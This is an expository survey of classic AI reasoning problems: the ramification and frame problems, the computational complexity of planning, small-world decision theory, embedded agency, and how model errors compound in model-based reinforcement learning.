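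H(F, do(a, s)) ≡ Caused(F, true, do(a, s)) ∨ [H(F, s) ∧ ¬Caused(F, false, do(a, s))]

Here H(F, s) means that fact F holds in situation s, and do(a, s) is the situation after action a is done in s. A fact is true afterwards if something caused it to be true, or if it was true before and nothing caused it to be false.

When the robot lifts latch 2, the action causes that latch to be up. No rule causes latch 1 to be down, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to be open. The program can no longer conclude that latch 1 drops instead, because the new rule only gives a cause for the suitcase being open, not for a latch falling.

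McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, got the same result without the extra predicate. They replaced constraints with "causal laws", which are rules of inference that run one way only. A program may use such a law to pass from "both latches are up" to "the suitcase is open", but it may not reason backwards from a closed suitcase to a lowered latch. To find the possible next states, take the old state S, the direct effects E and a candidate next state S′. The candidate passes if

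S′ = everything that follows by the causal laws from (S ∩ S′) ∪ E

In words, keep the facts that the old state and the candidate share, add the direct effects and apply the laws. The result must be exactly the candidate. The suitcase gives these results:

- If latch 1 is up and the suitcase is open, the shared fact is that latch 1 is up. Adding "latch 2 is up" lets the law deliver "the suitcase is open", so the candidate passes.
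- If latch 1 is down and the suitcase is closed, the shared fact is that the suitcase is closed. No law delivers "latch 1 is down", so the candidate fails.
- If latch 1 is up and the suitcase is closed, the law delivers "the suitcase is open", which contradicts the candidate.

The remaining state, in which latch 1 drops and the suitcase opens, is rejected because nothing causes either change. So every change in an accepted state is caused by the action or by a law.

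The two theories can differ when causes form a loop. Lin gives the smallest case, a rule by which a fact p causes itself. If p is false before an action, his equation allows it to be either true or false afterwards, because p, if true, would be its own cause. Likewise, if two meshed gears each cause the other to turn, the equation allows both to start turning when the robot does something unrelated, such as opening a window. McCain and Turner's test excludes this outcome because neither the shared facts nor the direct effect includes a turning gear, so the laws can't be used to derive one.

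Researchers also disagreed about what "caused" means. In an online debate in 1998, Peter Grünwald objected that Lin had never said what has to happen in the world for a fact to count as caused. He suggested in *Ramifications and sufficient causes* that perhaps the suitcase is caused to be open only when somebody puts the latches up, and not by the mere fact that they are up. He preferred a predicate that stands for an intervention, an event that sets a quantity to a value. Vladimir Lifschitz replied by citing the philosopher John Searle, who observed that gravity explains why a table presses on a rug, although gravity is not an event. Grünwald accepted that a theory of interventions alone would be too narrow, but thought it sufficient for most of the examples people were formalizing.

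The two rules give different predictions if the robot pushes the lid down while both latches are up. Under Lin's rule, the raised latches still cause the suitcase to be open, so it cannot stay shut. Under the other rule, putting the latches up opens the suitcase, but nobody is doing that now, so the lid stays where the robot leaves it. Lin's rule is right if the suitcase has a spring, and otherwise the other rule is right. In the same debate, Erik Sandewall suggested that logicians should treat standing dependencies and chains of changes differently. That seems sensible, but a designer still has to know whether the suitcase has a spring.

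Vo and Foo ask how a robot could close Lin's suitcase again, since it springs open when both latches are up. McCain and Turner had answered in 1997 that the robot can't only close the suitcase but must also move a latch. But a person can hold the lid down with both latches up. Vo and Foo therefore want to represent holding as an action whose direct effect is to keep something as it is. Such an action has its own preconditions, and it can fail if the robot isn't strong enough to resist the spring.

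### Effects that happen in sequence

Thielscher's method derives indirect effects one at a time. The program first computes the action's direct effects and leaves everything else unchanged, which gives an intermediate state. It then applies causal relationships, such as "if the first switch closes while the second is closed, the light comes on", until the state satisfies the constraints.

His relay circuit, which Vo and Foo describe, shows why the order can matter. It has three switches, a lamp, a relay and a light detector. The lamp lights when switches 1 and 2 are closed. The relay turns on when switches 1 and 3 are closed, and it then forces switch 2 open. The detector fires if it sees light, and stays on. At the start, switches 2 and 3 are closed and switch 1 is open. Somebody closes switch 1, and either of two sequences may follow:

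1. The relay turns on and opens switch 2 before the lamp gives any noticeable light. The detector stays off.
2. The lamp lights, the detector fires, and only then does the relay open switch 2. The lamp goes out but the detector stays on.

A theory that selects only the smallest change between the initial and final states misses the second outcome. In both final states, switch 1 is closed, switch 2 is open, the relay is on and the lamp is dark. In the second, the detector has also turned on, and this extra change rules the outcome out under minimal change. McCain and Turner's test rules it out too, because the lamp is dark in the final state and no law explains why the detector is on. Thielscher's method finds both outcomes because it goes through the intermediate states.

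It can't rule out either outcome, because the model has no timings. Suppose the lamp lights at once and the detector needs 2 milliseconds of light. The detector fires if the relay takes 10 milliseconds to open switch 2, but not if the relay takes 1 millisecond. A designer who adds those three figures to the model gets a single prediction, but without them the correct answer is that both outcomes are possible.

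Vo and Foo go further and treat the intermediate states as real moments in the world, even though they may violate the constraints. An agent may need these states to explain what it sees. If the detector is off, the lamp may never have lit, or it may have flashed too faintly to trigger the detector. The difference matters if the lamp is next to a gas leak, because a flash could ignite the gas.

Some chains of effects never reach a settled state. In another of Vo and Foo's circuits, closing a switch turns on one relay and turns off another, which opens a second switch. This reverses both relays, which closes the second switch again, and the cycle repeats until somebody opens the first switch or the battery runs down. Old electric doorbells buzz in a similar way. Vo and Foo argue that none of the theories of Lin, McCain and Turner, or Thielscher can represent this circuit. These theories are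 designed to find the settled state that follows an action, and this circuit doesn't have one. Vo and Foo's own theory represents the cycle as a series of states in time.

### When a constraint blocks the action

A constraint may add to what an action does, or it may prevent the action. Consider these two laws:

- A traffic light never shows red and green at once.
- A parking space never holds two cars at once.

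The two laws have the same logical form. When the controller turns the green light on, the red one should go off, so the first law gives the action an indirect effect. But a robot that tries to park in an occupied space shouldn't conclude that the other car will disappear. The second law instead gives parking an implied precondition, as the law about broken cars did for turning the key. Lin and Reiter named these two kinds of law ramification constraints and qualification constraints, and Vo and Foo later noted that nothing in the syntax distinguishes them.

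The same causal law can give one action an indirect effect and make another action impossible. *Tractable Epistemic Reasoning with Functional Fluents, Static Causal Laws and Postdiction* (2014) recounts McCain and Turner's example of Fred, a turkey who stops walking if somebody kills him but can't be brought back to life by making him walk. The causal law is that a dead turkey doesn't walk. If a hunter shoots Fred while he is walking, the only next state that passes McCain and Turner's test is the one in which he is dead and has stopped walking. If Fred is already dead and a program evaluates an action described as making him walk, no next state passes. A state in which he is dead and walking breaks the law, and a state in which he is alive contains a change without a cause, so the program treats the action as impossible.

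An indirect effect of one action can make a later action impossible. Vo and Foo take a case from Doherty and Kvarnström in which a passenger can board a plane if he has a ticket and is at the gate. At home, he puts a gun in his pocket. Under a general law, things in a pocket move with their owner, so an indirect effect of his trip to the airport is that the gun is at the gate. Under another law, nobody carrying a gun can board, so he can't board even though he has a ticket and is at the gate. If he tries anyway, he is arrested, which is a further indirect effect. A planner that checked only the ticket and the gate would produce a plan that leads to his arrest.

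*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) deals with this by separating contradictions from consequences. Its program works from an ontology, a set of general statements about classes of things. The paper's definition of a solution requires the program to detect when an action's effects contradict the ontology and forbids it to silently repair the new state. This is right for the parking space. For the traffic light, the designer has to write into the action itself that the red light goes off, but this little extra work is worth doing to prevent repairs that remove cars from the state.

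### What the solutions achieve

Programs can derive many indirect effects if the designer knows the constraints. Lin built a system that takes direct effects and causal rules and works out the full lists of facts that each action makes true or false. In a toy blocks example, the only effect he writes for stacking block 1 on block 2 is that block 1 is on block 2. The system derives that block 1 is no longer on the table and block 2 is no longer clear, using the rules that a block can be in only one place and that a block is clear when nothing is on it. It did this for all 18 actions with three blocks, and a designer can often replace the block numbers with variables to get rules for any set of blocks.

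Lin also says that most solutions proposed before researchers brought in causation were only of theoretical interest because they required too much computation. His system still needs a finite list of the members of every type of object, and the designer must write out all of each action's preconditions.

Other methods shift some of the work back to the designer. *Metatheory of actions* uses a list of which actions can affect which facts. Given this list and the law that dead turkeys don't walk, its logic derives that shooting Fred the turkey stops him walking. But the paper notes that the designer must first declare that shooting can affect walking, so the designer has to foresee part of the answer.

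The 2026 paper uses no causal rules or lists of indirect effects. A derived fact disappears exactly when every set of facts that supports it has lost a member. The designer still determines the direction in which changes spread, by deciding which facts the program stores and which it derives. For example, if the program stores the positions of the latches and derives from them whether the suitcase is open, lifting a latch can open the suitcase but can't lower the other latch.

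### Constraints nobody has written down

All these methods start from constraints that somebody has supplied. Vo and Foo call the premise behind this "domain omniscience": a fact changes if and only if the reasoner knows of an action that may change it. They find a stronger form in the 1989 work of Pednault, who explicitly assumed that his axioms contained all the causal laws connecting an action with a fact. This premise is reasonable for toy blocks, but a designer can't justify it for a living room. The ramification problem therefore has two parts. The technical part is deriving the effects of known constraints, which has good solutions except in the awkward cases above. The open-world part is that some constraints are unknown, and better derivation doesn't solve it.

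The robot that pushes a box across a rug illustrates both. Suppose the designer knows about mud. In Lin's notation, he could write

Causes(muddy(x) ∧ touching(x, y), dirty(y))

and add variables for the mud and the contact. He doesn't have to change the rule for pushing. Whenever a push brings the muddy box into contact with the rug, the program derives that the rug gets dirty, and a planner can look for another route. The same law covers muddy boots and the robot's own wheels. It would also cover an action that the designer adds next year, such as dragging a chair. This is the best argument for domain constraints, and it does weaken the claim that nobody can list every consequence, because one law can stand for a very large number of them.

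The law about mud has exceptions, though. The mud may have dried hard, or the rug may have a plastic sheet over it that the robot's sensors can't detect. Vo and Foo point out that indirect effects need qualifications just as direct ones do, so the designer must add "unless something is abnormal" to the law.

If the designer never thought of mud, all three causal theories predict that the rug stays clean, just as the plain default rule does. McCain and Turner's test rejects the state that will occur, because the model has no cause for the dirt. The causal theories exclude every change without a known cause. This stops them from predicting that a latch drops for no reason, but it also excludes real changes whose causes are missing from the model.

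An agent may discover a missing law by seeing its effects. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2014) describes an agent that buys coffee from a machine and has always believed that one person's purchase doesn't stop the next person from buying. One day the customer in front of it buys a coffee and the machine goes out of order, perhaps because the powder has run out, so the agent learns that buying coffee has a side effect it didn't know about. Varzinczak develops methods for revising such beliefs while changing the rest of the theory as little as possible. Vo and Foo use a cruder device, a "dummy action" that stands for whatever unknown event changed a fact, so that the program can accept the observation without contradiction.

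Both require the agent to be able to notice and represent the change. The coffee agent could already represent that the machine was out of order. But if the robot's model has no variable for dirt, it can't record that the rug is dirty. Its owner could tell it that the push was bad, but the robot would have to explain the complaint using variables it does have, such as its route and the type of floor. It might conclude that pushing any box across a rug is harmful. It would then take the long way round with clean boxes and still be willing to set the muddy one down on a white sofa.

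## How far does limited computation force an agent to leave things out?

A designer could try to stop the robot from treating the rug as the cause by adding variables to its model, such as mud on the box, mud on the robot's wheels and a plastic sheet over the rug. But each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so n variables give 2ⁿ states. Ten variables give 1,024 states and 30 give 1,073,741,824. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

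A transition model stored as a table needs a probability for every pair of present and next states under each action. For 30 two-valued features, that is more than 10¹⁸ numbers per action. Designers avoid this by recording only which features depend on which. If the next value of each feature depends on just three features of the present state, the model needs eight probabilities per feature, or 240 for all 30. *Planning Under Uncertainty* points out that many planning problems allow this kind of compression. A model with many features can therefore fit in a small file, and using it to work out what to do is harder than storing it.

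### What planning costs

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size n of its description. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) examines how hard it is to plan in STRIPS, the planning language of Fikes and Nilsson. "Propositional" means that every condition is a plain true-or-false statement, such as "block A is on block B". A problem consists of a list of conditions, actions with their preconditions and effects, a starting state and some goals. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goals is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.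 An efficient method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

Plans can be very long. With n conditions, the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a longer one would pass through some state twice and the planner could cut out the loop. For 30 conditions, that limit is about a billion steps. To check whether such a plan exists, a planner can try every state as a possible midpoint and then check each half of the plan in the same way. After 30 halvings, only single steps are left to check, and the planner has had to remember only about 30 midpoints at a time. But it may have to try a billion midpoints at every level, so this method saves memory but can take an enormous amount of time.

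Bylander also showed how to rewrite any program that runs in polynomial memory as a set of STRIPS actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. A planner that was fast on every STRIPS problem could therefore quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems such programs can solve. This holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. The agent in these problems knows the starting state completely and every action has one certain outcome, so planning can be intractable even with a perfect model.

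Deciding whether a plan exists becomes tractable if no action has any preconditions. An agent could always plan quickly by ignoring preconditions, but then it would try to start the car even with a potato in the tail pipe. Finding the shortest plan can remain hard even without preconditions. If actions may have two effects each, it is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

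Robots rarely know the starting state completely. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, found that an agent that can see the whole state can compute its best policy in polynomial time. If it sees only part of the state and acts for a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. With ten possible sensor readings per step, its next action after 20 steps could depend on which of 10²⁰ sequences of readings it has received.

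Whether a fully sighted agent can plan in polynomial time depends on how the designer describes the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis measure the problem's size by the number of states, whereas Bylander measures it by the number of conditions and actions. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* identifies this as the important difference when states are built from a short list of variables. A room with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible states, and a planning time polynomial in the number of states is polynomial in that billion.

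If an agent acts indefinitely and has only probabilistic information about the state, it can be undecidable whether some policy does better than a given threshold. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, and the result also holds when later rewards are discounted.

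An algorithm can still find a near-best policy if the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.95 and each reward is between 0 and 1. The total can then be at most 20, and everything after step 200 adds less than 0.001 to it. The agent can ignore those later steps and solve a finite problem, which is still hard but solvable. Without discounting, distant rewards count in full, so the agent can't ignore them, and Madani and colleagues' result also covers approximation in that case.

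### What survives the worst-case objection

All of these are worst-case results. A problem counts as intractable if every algorithm is slow on some cases, even if those cases never occur in practice. A problem can also have a huge number of states and still be easy to solve, as toy blocks show. By Bylander's count, ten blocks need 900 actions and 110 conditions, and the conditions allow about 10³³ combinations. Yet a child can always reach the goal by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most 20 moves. This may not be the shortest plan, which is hard to find even for blocks.

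Bylander was sympathetic to this objection. He accepted fast rules of thumb when partial or approximate solutions will do, and in other work he had found most planning problems easy under certain assumptions about how often each kind occurs. He also expected general-purpose planning to break up into many special-purpose methods. Such methods would suit a robot that only stacks blocks, but they are less help with a household robot, because nobody knows in advance which special cases will come up in a home.

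Settling for less than the best policy doesn't always help either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of partially observed problem, polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best, and in some cases cannot. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy among those with a short description, over a fixed number of steps, is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. This class is no harder than PSPACE and probably easier, but computer scientists still don't expect a polynomial-time method.

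So unless some widely believed conjectures are false, no planner can be both fast and reliable on every problem that these languages can express. Practical planners exploit structure and may do very well on problems that have it. A designer who can't count on such structure has to give up guaranteed reliability, wait longer or make the model smaller. The results don't show that a smaller model must lose anything important. That depends on how much harm each omission does, and on whether the agent or its designer can pick out the harmless ones.

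### Deciding what to ignore is also work

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined three robots with the same task. Each must retrieve its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a locked room where a bomb will soon go off.

The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery. The bomb is also on the wagon, so it comes out with the battery and explodes. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but didn't work out that pulling the wagon would move the bomb.

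The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. It proves that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving how often the wheels will turn. The last robot, R2D1, can label side effects as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant side effects to a list of things to ignore.

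Each of these robots has the variables and laws it needs. R1 may fail because it doesn't make an inference, and the other two run out of time because they check too much. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky, who explains that extra rules about relevance don't help a program that reasons by logical deduction. Adding a rule can't remove a conclusion, so the program still derives the useless ones and also derives statements that they are useless.

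Better probabilities don't solve the problem either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every detectable effect of pulling the wagon, including a 0.7864 chance that the wheels make an audible noise and a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. The robot still has to find the probability about the bomb among the others. If it had ten million probabilities and checked a thousand a second, the search could take almost three hours.

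Reasoning backwards from the goal makes the search smaller but doesn't fix where it should stop. A robot that needs to keep its battery intact can check only for things that could destroy the battery. This rules out the wall colour at once, so R1D1 seems foolish for considering it. But many things can destroy a battery, including heat, water and a fall down the stairs, and each has many causes.

Dennett also discusses stereotypes, which Minsky called "frames" and Roger Schank called "scripts". A robot with a script for making a sandwich attends to the bread and the knife and assumes that everything else is normal. This is fast because the designer has already decided what the robot can ignore. Dennett objects that such systems recover badly when the situation doesn't match the script, and that somebody then has to add a provision for the new case.

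Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars think the frame problem comes largely from the way the robots reason. According to Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), they point out that it arose in systems that could draw conclusions only by formal logic. They propose an alternative based on global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to pass their results to the rest of the mind. One process could then detect the bomb and raise the alarm while others dealt with the wagon. This avoids a single long queue of deductions, but each process must still recognise when it has something important to contribute.

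Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* that Hubert Dreyfus blamed this problem partly on the assumption that representations of the world guide intelligent behaviour. A simple robot that backs away whenever its bumper touches something has no stock of facts to search, because its designer has already decided that contact matters and the smell of gas doesn't. Similarly, a neural network that maps camera images straight to movements responds in a fixed time, having learned in training what to ignore.

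People don't settle these questions in advance either. Dennett remarks that anyone who has moved a piano knows how often people plan carefully and still miss an obvious obstacle. He suggests that people avoid disaster partly by remembering other people's mistakes and by checking their progress as they go. This makes it less important to consider everything at the start, provided that mistakes show up in time to correct them, which for R1 would have meant noticing the bomb on the way out.

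### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and each consequence a value, then chooses the act with the highest expected value. Binmore notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that many theorists now treat this as the rational way to choose in all circumstances, although Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world".

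Savage distinguished small worlds from large ones with two proverbs, which *Making decisions in large worlds* uses to define the terms. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Even in a small world, Savage's theory quickly becomes demanding, because he defines an act as any assignment of a consequence to every state. Five yes-or-no features give 32 states, and with only two possible consequences there are 2³² acts to compare, or about 4.3 billion.

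*The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) defines a small world as one whose structure the learner fully knows, and a large world as one where the learner can't anticipate everything that might be relevant. Chess is small by this definition because a player knows all the rules, but it is large if the test is feasibility, since the player can't follow every line of play to the end. Limited computation is therefore a problem even when an agent fully knows the structure of its world.

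A small world for the robot and its box might have two states, a muddy box and a clean one, and two acts, crossing the rug and going round it. Given a probability for mud and a value for each of the four results, the robot can easily choose an act. The hard part is deciding that mud is the uncertainty to consider. Savage conceded that he could not state criteria for selecting small worlds. He thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience, with no complete general principles.

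His theory can't easily fill this gap. To choose between candidate small worlds by expected value, the agent would need a larger world that includes what each candidate leaves out, and it would have to do the calculations it was trying to avoid in that larger world. R2D1 has the same problem with its list. In practice, a designer usually makes the choice, using judgement that may be good but isn't part of the theory the agent uses.

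### An agent inside its world

Reinforcement learning normally treats the agent and its environment as separate systems. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world and can't hold a full model of it. Suppose the world consists of 40 bits, and the agent's memory takes up 30 of them. The world has 2⁴⁰ possible states and the memory has 2³⁰, so on average each memory state must stand for 1,024 states of the world. A full copy of the world would also have to include the memory that contains the copy.

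Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) argue in their "big world hypothesis" that if the world is much bigger than the agent, the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy and should keep adjusting an approximate one to its present surroundings. For example, a delivery robot that can store only 100 doors can't learn all 10,000 in a city, but it can learn the doors of the building it is in and overwrite them when it moves to another.

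This counting argument works only if more states actually occur than the agent's memory can distinguish. If half of the 40 bits always duplicate the other half, only 2²⁰ states occur, and 30 bits of memory are more than enough to tell them apart.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, close this gap by assuming a suitably rich world. Their "universal-local environment" has two defining properties:

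- It is universal, which means that its rule of change can carry out any computation.
- It is local, which means that each cell changes by the same rule, based on a limited number of nearby cells.

Conway's Game of Life, for example, is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells, some for input, some for output and some for memory. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the patch's boundary, the rest of the world is a partially observable Markov decision process from the agent's perspective.

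No agent with finite memory can produce every behaviour. An agent with ten black-or-white memory cells has 1,024 possible memory states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a pattern that takes 2,000 steps to recur. A bigger memory allows longer patterns, but there is always a limit.

Their main result is about a quantity they call interactivity. It uses K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence x, and K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. For the agent's next T steps of inputs and outputs,

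interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

An agent that always turns left scores close to zero, because a very short program describes its future. An agent whose inputs and outputs are random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict them. A high score requires a future that is complicated but predictable from experience. The highest score an agent with capacity C can reach is between αC and C, apart from a constant, where α is a fraction below 1. Every agent's score is therefore limited, though a bigger agent can score higher.

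Lewandowski and colleagues add that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This is nearly true by definition for the version of interactivity that their learning program uses. The program compares the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning. If learning stops, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. By contrast, a robot rewarded for moving boxes around an unchanging room could stop learning once it had a good policy without losing any reward.

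The theorems also don't limit how accurate a model can be, or how well an agent can do a particular job. Lewandowski and colleagues connect interactivity with the ability to keep adapting only through a thesis they admit is speculative. The proofs assume an infinite world that can carry out any computation. That may describe the physical universe, but a robot that moves boxes in one room may need to distinguish only a few hundred situations.

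### Does more computing power remove the limit?

One view is that more computing power solves the problem for any task of fixed size. A computer that can't keep track of all 10,000 shelves in a warehouse today may do so easily in a few years. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that in the usual formulation of reinforcement learning, an agent can grow until its capacity exceeds that of a given environment. In their experiments, deep linear networks, which are neural networks without the usual nonlinear steps, sustained higher interactivity when they were wider or deeper. Standard nonlinear networks failed to sustain it, but none of the networks had more than four layers, and the agents observed only their own actions.

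How much a faster computer helps depends on the structure of the problem. If a planner has to enumerate every state, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about 40 yes-or-no features in the time 30 used to take, because ten more features multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A computer a million times faster can handle about 50. If the problem has enough structure that computing time grows only with the square of the number of features, the thousandfold speedup raises the number from 30 to nearly 950. Many useful problems are arguably closer to this second case.

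The opposing view is that faster computers move the limit on what an agent can model without removing it. New hardware is part of the world the agent has to model, and other people and machines use it too, so a trading program with a faster computer may face competitors that have become harder to predict. AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent without a capacity limit, considers every environment a computer could simulate, but no computer can run it. Faster machines also don't make undecidable problems decidable.

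Both views can be right because they concern different goals. An agent cannot completely model a world that contains it, however much computing power it has, but it may need very little computation to model that world well enough to move boxes. More computation would have saved R1D1, which had all the facts but too little time, but it would not help the household robot account for mud that no sensor recorded and no variable represents.

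## How much does an error or omission in the model cost?

How much harm a fault in a model does depends on the agent's objective and on how far ahead it plans. Mud that no sensor recorded may ruin an expensive rug or make no difference to anyone. The easiest case to analyse is a model that has the right states but slightly wrong probabilities.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the error in estimating a policy's value (its expected sum of discounted rewards) with an imprecise transition model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on how agents should explore.

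The lemma can measure the error in a prediction by total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a push leaves the box on the rug with probability 0.30 and the model puts this at 0.31, the distance is 0.01. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the model has the rewards right, and that each next-state distribution it predicts is within distance d of the true one. Then the model misjudges the value of any policy by at most

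γd / (1 − γ)²

The proof compares the true value of each state with its value in the model. Let Δ be the largest gap between the two in any state.

1. A state's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards agree, so any gap comes from the next state.
2. The model gives some next states the wrong probability. Total reward can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing an amount d of probability changes the average by at most d/(1 − γ).
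3. The model also misjudges how much the next states are worth, by at most Δ.
4. Together these give Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γΔ. Solving for Δ gives the bound.

If d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10 and the bound is 0.9, so the model is a fairly good guide. If γ rises to 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 and the bound is 99, which excludes almost nothing.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that count, and it rises from 10 to 100 between these two cases. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of this horizon. Over a longer horizon, the model can go wrong at more steps, and each mistake affects more of the later reward. Errors in the rewards matter less. At γ = 0.99, misjudging every reward by 0.01 adds an error of at most 1 point out of 100.

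The bound is also too pessimistic. Step 3 lets the model misplace a fresh 1 per cent of probability at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced 200 per cent, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model still has in the right place, which after t steps is at least (1 − d)ᵗ. After 200 steps that is about 13 per cent. With correct rewards, their bound is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

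For d = 0.01, the bound is about 0.83 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. They prove that no tighter bound is possible, using a pair of two-state models. A delivery robot has the same structure if it earns 1 point per step while it runs and its model omits a 1 per cent chance per step that it breaks down for good. At γ = 0.99, the robot's future is worth 100 points according to its model, but the true value is only 50.3.

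Now suppose a technician always repairs the robot after one lost step. The model has the same omission and the same d, but the true value is 99.0, so the omission makes a difference of about 1 point. How much a small error matters therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from what it failed to predict, which d doesn't measure.

The lemma as stated also requires a small error in every state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version, with a larger constant, that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model. Under that version, a robot that never leaves the kitchen loses nothing by having a poor model of the stairs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues from Lobel and Parr's result that tighter proofs won't produce better guarantees, so these must now come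 from changing what models learn to predict.

### How errors build up over a long prediction

To predict 20 steps ahead, an agent usually predicts one step, feeds the result back into the model and repeats. Each prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

Suppose the model is wrong by at most ε at each step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of the real world can stretch the difference between two states. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. The error after k + 1 steps is at most L times the error after k steps, plus a new ε. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to show that the error after k steps is at most

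ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

For a model that misplaces a box by up to 1 millimetre per step, the limits are as follows.

| Value of L | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.2 | 26 mm | 187 mm | 45 m |

These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. When a robot pushes a box into a corner, the walls remove small errors in the box's position, so L is below 1. When it pushes with one finger slightly off centre, the box turns and the finger ends up further off centre, so L is above 1. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), L is usually above 1 in chaotic systems and in handling tasks with a lot of contact.

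That paper proposes a model that predicts the state after K steps in a single prediction, so no errors feed into later steps. But this prediction gets harder to learn as K grows, and the paper acknowledges that its method moves the difficulty elsewhere. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several other remedies and finds that they help but don't eliminate the problem.

A simpler remedy is to make only short predictions. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which stores states the agent has visited in the real environment. It repeatedly picks one at random, uses the model to predict a few steps from there under the current policy, and trains the policy on the results. This gives the agent plenty of practice, but an error has only a few steps in which to grow.

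On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as soft actor-critic, the model-free method it builds on, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the model's predictions from 1 step to 15 during training. Predictions of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced a worse policy, and predictions of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. Predicting only one step ahead throughout training still gave much of the benefit.

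The first bound that Janner and colleagues derived for MBPO implied that the best length for its short predictions was zero, which means not using the model at all. They had assumed that the model gets much worse as soon as the policy changes. They then measured how the error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, and found that it grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data. When they put that measurement into the formula, short predictions were worthwhile if the model was accurate enough.

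Later tests showed that short predictions do not guarantee good performance. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran MBPO on 15 tasks from another set, the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) counts seven of these tasks on which MBPO did no better than a random policy. The runs used one-step predictions, so errors could not compound.

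Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found two causes. The first was that the model learned to predict the state and the reward together, and because the two had different scales, the reward had almost no effect on training. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero even though the real ones were clearly positive. The second cause was that the model predicted changes in the state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions much more uncertain in these tasks. After they fixed both, the method beat soft actor-critic in five of the seven tasks.

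Other researchers questioned the advice to keep predictions short. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) varies prediction length based on how reliable the model seems in each region. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes long predictions workable by using 100 separately trained models and a technique that keeps the networks' internal values in a stable range.

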